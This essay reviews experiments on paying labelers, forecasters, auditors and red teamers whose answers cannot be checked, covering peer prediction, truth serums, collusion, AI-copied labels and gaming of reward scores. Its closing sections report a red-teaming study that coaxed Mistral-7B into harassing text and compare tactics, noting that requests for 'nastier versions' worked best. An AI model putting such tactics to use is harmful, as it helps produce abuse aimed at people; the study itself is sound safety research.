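A truthful mechanism makes honesty each person's best choice if the others are honest. It works only if people notice this and expect others to notice it too. In experiments, they often don't, and in one well-known game, people were most honest when their pay didn't depend on their answers. The theory also leaves out labelers who want to influence the model and outside testers who want to keep a client.

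### A game about candy

Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online test of peer prediction, with 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk (*Trick or Treat*, 2014). In the game, a group of players visits one of two houses, each equally likely. One house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player secretly gets one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each player according to what the others say.

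The candy stands for a labeler's opinion. Because everyone visits the same house, a player who gets a gummy bear should think the others are more likely than usual to have one too. Under the first payment rule, if the others are honest, this player can expect to earn about 90 cents by telling the truth and 57 cents by lying.

Players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. The first two rules compared each player's claim with one other player's and paid for a match. The other two compared each player's claim with those of all three others and paid most for agreeing with two of them but not the third.

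| Payment rule | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay per round if all give the same answer | Games that ended honest | Games that ended with all giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one peer, more for "M&M's" | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 5% | 46% on "M&M's" |
| Match one peer, equal pay | $0.98 | $1.50 | under 4% | 36% on "gummy bears" |
| Match two of three, version A | $0.90 | $0.80 | none | not an equilibrium |
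| Match two of three, version B | $0.50 | $0.15 | none | under 2% |

Under the first two rules, lying together paid better than honesty, and players learned to do it during the game. Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone said "M&M's" rose from 8% to about 46%. Under the second, neither answer paid more, but gummy bears were slightly more common, and players used that to coordinate.

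The results for the last two rules are a bigger problem for the theory. These rules removed the reward for everyone giving the same answer, and players mostly stopped doing it, but no group settled on honesty. Under version A, more than half of players answered almost at random, perhaps because the payment table was too complicated to work out. Under version B, players earned an average of 57 cents a round, more than the 50 cents they would have earned if everyone had been honest. Making honesty pay better than the most obvious kind of lying wasn't enough, because players found other patterns that paid more.

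Gao, Mao and colleagues also had people play alone for a fixed 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round.

This comparison favors flat pay less than it seems to, because players see the candy without any effort, so telling the truth is the easiest thing to do when nothing else pays more. A labeler has to read two long answers before having an honest opinion to report, and flat pay gives no reason to read them. The researchers suggest peer prediction may do better where honesty takes much more work than the alternatives. They also think fixed groups may have encouraged strategic play. A lab can easily avoid that by changing each labeler's peers and hiding their answers. The instructions also told players that false claims were acceptable, and few employers would tell labelers the same.

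### Telling people that an algorithm detects lies

The Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, has done better in some trials. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and report the results, with a cent for each reported head. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. The control group reported 43% tails. The other group read that MIT researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the highest-scoring third would earn an extra 50 cents. They reported 47% tails, so the apparent cheating fell by more than half.

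The higher possible earnings don't seem to explain the improvement, because raising the ordinary group's pay to match didn't make that group more honest. But the researchers never told people how the score worked, and they concede that the threat of a lie-detecting algorithm could by itself have made people more honest.

The coin test also fits the theory badly. The truth serum relies on people treating their own answer as evidence about other people's, but the result of one person's fair coin flip isn't evidence about anyone else's. However, people who reported more heads also predicted that others would report more heads. Frank and colleagues take this as support for the theory's main assumption, but it could also mean that people who cheat expect others to cheat.

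In a second experiment, which used dice, one group only heard about the algorithm, while another also saw a score beside each option as they chose. Both groups were more honest than people who got neither. The group that saw the scores reported most honestly, but its advantage over the group that only heard about the algorithm wasn't statistically significant. If the payment rule were the main reason these groups were more honest, showing people what it rewarded should have made a clearer difference.

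Other evidence for the truth serum has the same weakness. In a survey by Leslie John and colleagues, which Gao, Mao and colleagues cite, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under the truth serum than without it. That survey also told them that the method rewarded honesty but didn't explain the scoring.

In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared many social and financial incentives for online workers analyzing the content of websites, including one that used a description of the truth serum. Most had little effect. Workers were more accurate when a financial incentive also made them think about how their peers would answer. Thinking about other people's answers may make workers look at the material again, whether or not the bonus formula is good.

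Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to separate these effects. They published their plan in advance and asked 706 people in the UK how far they agreed with seven statements about topics such as torture, free choice and moral responsibility. One group got the truth serum, with a £1 bonus for the top third. The other groups got ordinary pay, were offered an equal bonus for "quality", or predicted other people's answers without a bonus.

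An earlier study by Schoenegger found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of the seven statements. This time, it made no significant difference to any of them compared with ordinary pay. One statement narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007, and the researchers don't rule out effects too small for their sample to detect.

The people in this survey had little reason to misstate their views on moral responsibility. If nearly all of them were already honest, even a payment rule that made everyone honest would have changed few answers. In the coin experiment, people could earn money by lying, and some did. Both results can therefore be right, and a lab should expect such a rule to help more when labelers have some reason to lie, such as believing that the client wants a particular answer.

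But neither result shows that the formula itself matters. A better test, not used in any experiment described here, would give two groups the same message about an algorithm, then pay one group by the truth serum and the other at random. If both became equally honest, the message would be the cause.

### Paying forecasters by comparison with their peers

Forecasts allow a stricter test, because researchers can compare them with what happens later. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, followed 891 online workers for a week as they predicted 18 events, such as soccer results and the price of Bitcoin. Some earned money for accuracy once the outcomes were known. Others earned a daily bonus from a peer-prediction rule similar to Dasgupta and Ghosh's. The researchers designed the two schemes to pay the same on average.

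Workers on daily peer-based pay returned to the site more often and changed their forecasts more than workers paid for accuracy, but their forecasts were no better. Their average final score was 0.720, compared with 0.725 for workers paid for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. On easy questions, forecasts combined by one method scored 0.876 under peer-based pay and 0.929 under accuracy pay. The researchers think the daily bonus encouraged people to revise forecasts that needed little revision. A similar bonus might likewise make labelers more visibly active without improving their judgments.

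A third group was paid for accuracy and saw each day how their peer-prediction scores ranked, but wasn't paid for those scores. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those of the group paid only for accuracy. They seemed better on hard questions, but the difference wasn't significant. Mandal and colleagues therefore recommend using peer scores as feedback. They also cite a more favorable trial by Goran Radanovic and colleagues, in which a peer-prediction rule worked well for students grading one another.

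Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 rules for paying people whose answers nobody can check, and found "limited and generally weak" evidence that the rules improve honesty. Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, and attributes much of the weakness in the evidence to the rules' complexity, because researchers can't easily test a rule that participants can't understand.

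In one of the most promising trials in the review, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and paid some of them simply for coming close to the predictions of "superforecasters", forecasters with excellent records. This group's forecasts were significantly better than those of people on flat pay and almost as good as those of people paid for accuracy. The group also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the people paid for accuracy. But as Lehmann points out, participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. Paying people to match experts is more like a spot check than like comparing ordinary labelers with one another, so the trial mostly supports having a trusted group to compare labelers with.

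The newest rules for preference labels have even less evidence behind them. Chen and colleagues also tested their ranking rule against dishonest reports, including coordinated ones. The rule usually favored honesty, but no one in these tests was deciding how to answer in order to earn money.

### Should a lab explain the rule?

If complexity is the problem, a simple rule that people understand should work better. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, designed one for yes-or-no questions. The payer first announces the share of people it expects to say yes. Someone who says yes then earns

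actual share of yes − expected share of yes

and someone who says no earns the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose a lab announces that it expects 60% of labelers to prefer the first of two answers. A labeler who reads both and prefers the second has some evidence that the first is less popular than expected. Choosing the second is then the better bet, even if most people still prefer the first.

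The researchers tested this on 210 students, who had to guess which of two boxes of colored balls was the real one. Before each guess, they could see a ball from the real box by first counting the zeros in a grid. Compared with flat pay, students did the counting 14 to 16 percentage points more often under the bet and 23 points more often when paid for correct guesses. In a second study, more people in the UK admitted to breaking Covid guidance under the bet than under flat pay. The researchers found that merely mentioning the expected share couldn't explain this difference.

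This is the best evidence here that a peer-based rule can work when people know exactly how it pays. The first study is especially relevant to labeling because it measured willingness to do tedious work before answering. To use the bet, a lab would need an expected share for every pair of answers, perhaps from its reward model, and labelers would have to find that share reasonable before reading the answers. Labelers can also lose money on a bet, so the lab would have to deduct losses from a base payment.

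Explaining a more complicated rule can backfire. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied the binarized scoring rule, a standard way to ask people for a probability. Someone who reports a probability q that an event will happen wins a fixed prize with probability

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it doesn't

The honest answer gives the highest overall chance of the prize. But telling people about these incentives made them answer untruthfully more often. When people chose directly among the possible payments, most didn't pick the one that is best in theory.

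*Belief Elicitation*, a 2020 version of the same work, reports that when people had full information, the error rate was more than 40% and only 15% consistently told the truth. People were most honest when they didn't see the figures. False answers tended toward the middle, and *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed this pattern in the original data.

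For example, if someone believes that an event has a 20% chance, reporting 35% instead lowers their overall chance of winning the prize from 84% to about 82%. That loss is easy to overlook. The false report might look like a good trade because it raises their chance of winning by about 22 percentage points if the event happens and lowers it by only about 8 points if it doesn't, but the event probably won't happen.

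Simply asking may sometimes work as well. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which rules like this one didn't always get better answers online than unpaid questions did.

A lab could tell labelers that honesty pays best and leave out the formula, which might work for a one-off survey. But labelers who do hundreds of comparisons a week will see which answers earn more, much as the candy players learned to say "M&M's". The 2020 study also found that people became less truthful when they learned about the incentives gradually. For long projects, a simple rule that labelers can check for themselves seems safer than one that works only if they don't understand it.

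### Labelers who want to change the model

The discussion so far has covered only lying for money. Lehmann notes that people who care what the payer does with their answers need a different kind of rule. For example, a labeler might want a chatbot to favor a political view or to stop apologizing so much.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show how lying can help such a person. Suppose a lab must choose between two styles of answer. The balanced style scores 0.5 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, and the terse style scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. One of its two labelers cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. If both report honestly, the balanced style gives a total satisfaction of 1 and the terse style 0.75, so the lab picks the balanced one.

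Now the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. The balanced style appears to be worth 0 to them, so the reported totals become 0.5 for balanced and 0.75 for terse, and the lab picks the terse style. The first labeler's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.

A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting like this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, and no further assumptions about what they want, any strategyproof method gives them, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would. Collecting more labels doesn't raise this limit.

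The proof treats training as an election in which the candidates are possible models. A classic theorem shows that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two candidates. A labeler who decides alone may pick a model the other nine dislike, and if only two models can ever win, everyone may dislike both.

Real labelers agree about a great deal, so the loss will usually be far smaller than in the worst case. The paper proposes a method that does better if the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behavior, such as warmth, independently of the others. The method estimates from each person's labels how much weight they give each feature, then uses the median weight instead of the average. If five labelers give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last one exaggerates to 50, the average jumps from 3 to 12 but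 the median stays at 3. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the model that does best under the least favorable ones consistent with the data.

A labeler can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are imprecise, but quadrupling the labels per person halves the possible gain. One part of the method's error grows in proportion to the number of labelers, so a lab that doubles its workforce needs four times as many labels from each person to keep that part the same. Labs that hire thousands of people for short projects would struggle to collect enough labels from each person.

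A standard remedy in economics is to charge each person for the harm their report causes others. In the example, the false report leaves the second labeler 0.5 worse off, so the first would be charged 0.5 for a gain of 0.25 and would do better to be honest. But the lab would have to deduct this fine from a base wage, and it would need to know what a slightly warmer chatbot is worth to each labeler in dollars. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments, which they consider often impractical.

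An ordinary bonus for agreement does little to deter lying. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, at the earlier rate of 71 cents per point, a false label costs the labeler about 43 cents on average if honest labelers agree 80% of the time. A labeler who lies on the five comparisons in a batch that concern a favorite cause gives up about $2 of the $20 that honest work would bring, and some people would accept that loss. Doubling the bonus would raise the loss to only $4, and the lab would have to double it for everyone because it can't tell who cares enough to lie anyway. Spreading each sensitive topic over many labelers, so that nobody judges more than a few of its comparisons, would probably work better and cost less.

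### Testers paid by the company they test

An outside firm that tests a lab's model has a different reason to soften its report, because the lab decides whether to hire the firm again. Suppose the contract pays $50,000 a year, and reporting an embarrassing weakness would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Reporting the weakness would then cost the firm $15,000 on average.

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were typically higher.

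The researchers then tested a new system in a two-year experiment. According to 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of development programs, 233 of 473 plants entered the new system and the rest kept the old one. The researchers assigned auditors to these 233 plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of the audits, and in the second year auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

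Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed when they should have failed. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. Since the new system combined several changes, comparing the two groups can't show how much each change contributed.

The testing firm example suggests why the choice of auditor could matter so much. If rechecks cover one report in ten and always catch an omission, the firm would need to lose $150,000 each time it was caught to offset the $15,000 it gains by leaving something out. With random assignment, an embarrassing report doesn't affect the firm's next contract, so even a modest bonus for accuracy could be enough.

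AI labs could pay into a similar pool, and an independent body could choose the tester for each model. It would have to choose at random from qualified firms only, since a specialist in biological weapons can't easily replace one in computer security. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest had part of this structure, because several labs and a government institute shared the cost.

Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but if a second team finds a jailbreak that the first team missed, the first may have been dishonest, lazy or unlucky. The body running the pool could ask for complete records of the attempts or sometimes plant a weakness in the model, which would make it harder to produce a clean report without doing the work.

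The case for a pool also depends on who will read the report. A lab that tests a model privately to find problems it can fix usually wants to hear bad news, and it can learn more by choosing testers who know its systems well. The lab's conflict of interest is much stronger when the report goes to a regulator or the public, or when a bad result would delay a release.

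## Collusion, shared shortcuts and answers written by AI

Labelers' answers can match without anyone doing the task. Labelers may agree on answers in advance, take the same shortcut (such as judging responses by length), or copy from the same AI. Agreeing in advance requires communication and seems to be rare at ordinary rates of pay. Shortcuts and AI tools are harder to deal with because labelers who have never met can use the same one, and paying labelers for matching answers rewards them all.

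### Collusion on Mechanical Turk

*Do mturkers collude in interactive online experiments?* (Ghita, 2023) tested how often online workers collude by giving 650 people on Mechanical Turk a way to profit from it. In each of ten rounds, players chose from a list of ten numbers. One number appeared on everyone's list, and the other nine were unique to that player. Players earned 20 cents whenever they and someone else in their group of six picked the common number. Someone guessing alone could expect to earn about 8 cents over the ten rounds, while two group members who compared lists could earn $2 each.

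Ghita didn't tell 522 of the players that they could communicate. They picked the common number 10.15% of the time, almost exactly as often as they would have by guessing. Explicitly forbidding communication made no significant difference. Ghita told the other 128 that they could communicate, and eight of them picked the common number in all ten rounds. But these eight gave nearly identical answers to the questions after the game, so they were probably one person with several accounts.

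Ghita then raised the maximum bonus to $25 and recruited 320 new players. Eleven of them, or 3.4%, picked the common number in at least nine rounds, which someone guessing would do less than once in 100 million tries. The eleven had different internet addresses and described their strategies in different words, so they were probably separate people.

Labelers have more opportunity to collude than these players did. The players had less than an hour to find a partner and had to compare new lists in every round. Labelers on a long project may share a group chat for months, and a single agreement could cover every comparison.

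A small ring gains little if the lab scores each labeler against randomly chosen peers. Suppose 3% of the labelers on a large project follow a secret code that has nothing to do with quality and makes them say "A" 60% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's chance-agreement rule, they score 0.48 on average when paired with one another and 0 when paired with anyone else. Their overall average is about 0.014, compared with about 0.27 for honest work. A ring does better on a small project, where its members are paired with one another more often.

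Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on bounty hunters. Friends gain little by sharing an attack when only the first report earns a bounty, but they can gain more in a contest that pays for every successful break.

### Rented accounts

One person with many accounts can form a larger ring than a few friends. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* draws on undercover reporting in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so an account holder there can let someone in a poorer country do the work and split the pay with them.

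The reporters advertised for workers, offering 40% of an account's earnings, and talked to six interested people in Kenya. One said that the owner of a Canadian account already paid 50%. Another claimed to manage a team of workers and said that Outlier had blocked 40 of their accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts.

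These claims came from people looking for a deal, and some of the sellers were swindlers. The reporters paid one of them $100 for an account that never arrived. But the trade seems to be large, since Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real or fake accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*.

When an account is rented, the person doing the labeling isn't the one who passed the screening. Renters may still work carefully, and one of the Kenyan workers said that platforms suspend accounts mainly for poor work. A team that runs 40 accounts can also look like 40 independent people. If one person labels the same pair from ten accounts, the lab counts that person's preference ten times.

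### When everyone prefers the longer answer

Labelers who use the same shortcut can agree more often than labelers who read carefully. Suppose two labelers pick the longer answer. They agree on 95% of shared comparisons, and each says "A" 60% of the time, so their chance agreement is 52%. The chance-agreement rule gives them 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43, compared with 0.28 for honest labelers. At the earlier rate of 71 cents per point, they earn about $31 for a batch of 100 comparisons with almost no effort. Honest labelers earn $20, which only just compensates them for the effort of reading.

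Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, but they assumed that labelers learn nothing about each comparison except the opinion the lab is asking for. Gao and colleagues, who favor spot checks, point out that anyone can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. They prove that such easily seen features cause trouble for every payment rule that relies only on labelers' reports and is designed without knowing how their opinions are related.

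The proof starts from the fact that such a rule bases pay only on patterns of agreement. Of any two patterns, one pays at least as well as the other. That pattern could come from labelers reporting length, and the other from labelers reporting quality. Labelers would then earn at least as much by reporting length, and would avoid the work of reading the answers.

The theorem shows that every such rule fails in some cases, but a rule can still work in others. If labelers who go by length agreed on only 70% of comparisons, they would score 0.18. Paying more than $2 per point would then make honest work pay best, because honest labelers' ten extra points per batch would more than cover their $20 of effort. But a careful batch would cost the lab at least $56 instead of $20. When labelers who go by length score 0.43, raising the rate only makes the shortcut more attractive.

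The habit can also spread without any agreement among labelers. Suppose careful readers prefer the longer answer 65% of the time. A labeler who always picks the longer answer then scores 0.13 against an honest peer and 0.43 against a peer who also picks by length. Once more than a third of a labeler's peers pick by length, the labeler scores higher by doing the same than by reading, so no rate of pay per point can make reading worthwhile.

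Spot checks can fix this. Suppose careful labelers match a trusted person 25 percentage points more often than labelers who go by length, and the lab pays $8 per match. A careful labeler then earns an average of $2 more per check, so ten checks cover the $20 of effort if the other 90 comparisons pay a fixed amount.

If the lab pays for agreement on those 90 comparisons instead, a labeler who starts reading while everyone else goes by length loses about 21 cents per comparison. The checks have to make up for that loss as well as the effort of reading, so the lab needs about 19 checks.

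Checks are less effective when the shortcut usually leads to the better answer. If careful labelers agree with the trusted person only five percentage points more often than labelers who use the shortcut, the lab needs 50 checks instead of ten. It can avoid this by checking pairs in which the shorter answer is better about half the time.

### Paying only for what the shortcut misses

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proposes a layered scheme that needs no trusted checks. People can report signals that take little effort as well as their considered judgment, and the payer rewards each layer only for what it adds to the lower-effort ones.

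In their example, ten people evaluate essays. They can note an essay's length, judge its writing, or read closely enough to judge its overall quality. Well-written essays are usually good. If the payer rewards all information about other people's reports equally, someone who stops at the writing earns almost 99% as much as someone who reads closely. Once the payer sets aside everything that length and writing predict, the close reader's report contains 2.8 times as much information about other people's judgments of quality.

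That remaining information is a tiny part of the total, so the payer has to reward it heavily. The cheapest version that makes close reading worthwhile gives quality a weight of about 424, writing a weight of 0.56, and length almost none. The large weight also magnifies errors in estimating how much a person's report adds, which makes pay much less predictable.

For preference labels, the lab would compute chance agreement only among pairs that look alike at a glance, such as all the pairs in which answer "A" is longer. Labelers who go by length choose "A" on nearly all of these pairs, so they agree no more than chance would predict and score about 0. If honest labelers choose "A" on 70% of these pairs and agree on 80%, their chance agreement is 58%, so they score 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22.

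Kong and Schoenebeck assume that people who know more can predict what people who know less would say. This assumption is often reasonable. If you ask which US state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida, and someone who knows that the answer is Maine can usually predict that guess.

A harder requirement is that the lab must know the layers or collect enough answers from each person to work them out. Length is easy to measure, but sorting pairs by length won't stop labelers who choose the answer with the more confident tone. At least two people must also find close reading worthwhile, because otherwise a close reader has nobody to match.

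### How many workers use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize research abstracts. That task is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot.

Later measurements differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. Ghita's results from 2022 may therefore be too reassuring about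 Mechanical Turk today.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a similar figure for Prolific. In keystroke data collected from 928 people between May and July 2025, about 9% submitted answers that they seemed not to have written themselves, despite measures to deter this. This group performed up to 1.5 standard deviations better than everyone else, so a lab that selects labelers by test scores may end up selecting people who use AI.

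In a survey of about 800 Prolific users, nearly a third reported using AI for some of their survey work, according to Stanford GSB. This is compatible with 8% or 9% of people using it in any one survey if many people do so only occasionally.

AI agents that complete whole surveys on their own still seem uncommon. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't given them access to its detector.

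Labeling vendors have had trouble with AI-written work too. Futurism, summarizing an Inc investigation, reported that spammers in a Scale AI program submitted so much of it that the company advised supervisors to use ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies.

Asking people not to use AI may help a little. Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 Prolific users for AI use without this request and none of 50 with it, but the difference could be chance. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless replies, such as answering "yes" to an open-ended question.

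Most of these methods rely on signs of AI in how people enter text, but a preference label is a single click. A labeler can take a screenshot of the two answers, ask a chatbot which is better, and click its choice without copying or pasting anything.

It isn't yet clear how pay affects any of this. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes an ongoing randomized trial that varies base pay, bonuses and penalties for using AI. The trial is planned to end on December 31, 2026.

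### Scoring labelers against the AI's own answers

Copying from an AI makes bonuses tied to gold questions very expensive, and it similarly undermines paying labelers for agreement. If two labelers copy from the same model and agree 95% of the time, they score 0.43, the same as the two who went by length.

The AI probably also predicts honest opinions better than length does. Suppose its choices match those of careful readers 75% of the time. A labeler who copies the AI then scores 0.23 even if every peer is honest. Reading earns only five more points per batch, so the lab has to pay at least $4 per point, or $112 for a careful batch, to make up for the $20 of effort. If more than a fifth of the peers copy, no rate is high enough to make reading worthwhile.

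Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, found a case in which GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. If labelers were paid according to how closely their labels related to other labelers' labels, someone who copied GPT-4 could earn more than an expert who read everything.

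Their remedy resembles the layered scheme, with the AI's answer as the low-effort layer. The lab has a model label the comparisons, groups them by the model's choice, and computes chance agreement within each group. Where the lab's model chose "A", labelers who copy from the same model also choose "A" nearly every time and score about 0. If honest labelers choose "A" on 80% of these pairs and agree on 80%, their chance agreement is 68% and they score 0.12. The lab pays only for agreement that the AI's answers can't explain, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone used AI.

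The researchers tested the new score on 10,461 comparisons between model answers. They replaced some of the real labelers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or almost always gave the most common label. Given one real labeler and one cheater picked at random, the new score ranked the real labeler higher 85% of the time, compared with 70% for a standard rule that subtracts chance agreement and 65% for counting matches. In the worst tenth of trials, the figure was at most 77% for the new score and at most 43% for the standard rule, worse than tossing a coin.

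The method depends on the lab guessing which model people copy from. When the lab and the cheaters used the same model, honest labels were consistently more closely related to each other than to copied labels. When they used different models, copied labels often stayed strongly related to human labels even after sorting. A lab that isn't sure which model was used can compute the score with several models and use the lowest result. The method can't rule out more elaborate cheating, in which labelers form an opinion and then blend it with the AI's answer.

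Some real labelers scored below the average cheater. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest that these labelers had unusually hard comparisons or were also cheating. A careful labeler who shares the AI's taste would also score badly, because their labels add little to what the AI has already provided. It therefore seems safer to use the score to decide whose work to check than whose pay to withhold.

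The five models in the tests date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model that predicts people's choices more accurately would leave honest labelers less agreement to be paid for. If their score fell from 0.12 to 0.03, the lab would have to pay four times as much per point to cover the same effort, and it would struggle to tell a score that small from luck in a batch of 100 comparisons.

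## How the score that sets the pay gets gamed

A lab seldom knows what a label or a finding is worth when it has to pay for it, so it pays for something it can measure, such as an attack's success rate, severity or novelty, the number of reports, or a reviewer's approval. People then work on whatever the lab measures, as expected from the multitasking argument, and they can do so without breaking any rules. A red teamer who earns $50 per working prompt can collect $2,000 by rewording one trick 40 times, but the lab learns about only one weakness.

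### Rewarding harm and novelty together

One response is to make the score include more of what the lab wants. Rehse and colleagues want rewards to rise with both harm and novelty, partly because a novelty reward can coordinate people who never talk to each other. Each report of a weakness lowers the reward for the next report of it, which gives people a reason to look for different weaknesses.

Rehse and colleagues also propose separating four roles. The developer supplies the model and commissions an independent organizer, who recruits red teamers and validators and gives them access to the model. Red teamers can't validate their own findings, because they would profit from a generous verdict. The proposal also matches validators to the product, so physicians or medical scientists would judge a medical chatbot.

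The developer would pay the costs, including the rewards. A well-tested model produces fewer findings to pay for, so the developer would have a reason to test thoroughly beforehand. Rehse and colleagues compare this to the way companies pay for their own financial audits. But an outside body would have to choose the organizer, for the same reason that plants in Gujarat shouldn't have chosen their own pollution auditors.

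The proposal also leaves open how to pay validators. A fee for each accepted finding would encourage them to accept too many, and a share of the unspent budget would encourage them to reject too many. An hourly wage avoids both problems, as long as someone rechecks a sample of their decisions.

### Two experiments with a novelty bonus

The same three economists then tested the reward formula on 1,075 people from Prolific, 521 in April 2025 and 554 in July. Each participant had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an open model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. Walter (2026) reports the results in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*.

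OpenAI's moderation software scored every output for harassment from 0 to 1. A second program converted each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored its novelty from 0 to 1 by its distance from the most similar earlier output in the same group. The comparison left out outputs from the participant's current chat, so people could refine an idea without lowering their novelty score.

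One group saw only the harassment scores and earned a bonus in proportion to the highest one in each chat. The other group saw both scores and earned a bonus in proportion to the highest value of

harassment × novelty

An output with a harassment score of 0.6 and a novelty score of 0.4 would earn 60% of the full bonus in the first group but only 24% in the second. If the second group did worse, lower pay could be the reason. In July, the researchers therefore shifted the novelty scale to run from 1 to 2 when calculating pay, so the same output would earn 84%. They reasoned that if the novelty bonus had the same effect before and after the change, the amount of pay probably wasn't the cause.

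| Average score | April, harassment bonus | April, novelty bonus | July, harassment bonus | July, novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

With the novelty bonus, the combined score fell by about a fifth in both experiments, because harassment dropped and novelty barely changed. The researchers had predicted that the score would rise. The two-sided p-values for the combined score are 0.050 and 0.074, so neither experiment is strong evidence alone, but their results are consistent. The evidence for the drop in harassment is stronger, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.016.

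Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the results. In April, people with the novelty bonus sent slightly fewer messages per chat (8.5 compared with 9.3). In July, when they could earn more than the other group, they sent about as many (9.5 compared with 9.7) and still did worse. However, the July scale both raised pay and weakened the penalty for copying. An exact copy of an earlier output earned nothing in April, but in July it earned as much as it would have in the harassment-only group.

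According to Walter, people did the main task less well because they had to attend to two goals. The same tactics produced less harassment under the novelty bonus. In April, for example, chats in which people promoted violence averaged 0.23 with the bonus and 0.35 without it. A low novelty score may also have led some people to abandon an approach that worked. They could tell from the score that the output resembled earlier ones, but not what to try instead.

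The novelty bonus looks better if we ignore nearly harmless outputs. Among outputs with a harassment score of at least 0.5, average novelty was higher with the bonus in both experiments (0.425 versus 0.406 in April, and 0.419 versus 0.403 in July). The combined score was also higher with the bonus in April (0.330 versus 0.310), but almost the same in July. With a cutoff of 0.75, the combined score was significantly higher with the bonus only in July.

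Walter therefore recommends a quality floor, a minimum level of harm that an output must reach before it earns anything for novelty. That seems sensible, but the experiments didn't test it, because the researchers applied the cutoffs only after participants had finished. The cutoffs may also have removed more of the weaker participants from the novelty group, which would make the remaining outputs look better.

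Skill mattered more than the bonus formula. The half of participants who earned the most in bonuses produced nearly all of the combined score, and the novelty bonus didn't improve results in either half. Many people typed abuse themselves, apparently expecting the model to reply with abuse. Hate speech appeared in 37% to 48% of chats, yet in April the three most common tactics had average harassment scores of about 0.19 to 0.35. Asking for more examples or nastier versions averaged 0.55 or more. These requests may look more effective than they are, because people are likely to ask for a nastier version only after the model has started to cooperate. Still, an hour of training in indirect tactics might improve results more than a new bonus formula.

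The participants weren't professional red teamers, and they attacked one old model for one kind of harm. Professionals might handle two goals better, though they would also face much stronger safeguards. No human validators took part, so the experiments didn't test the validation half of the 2024 proposal.

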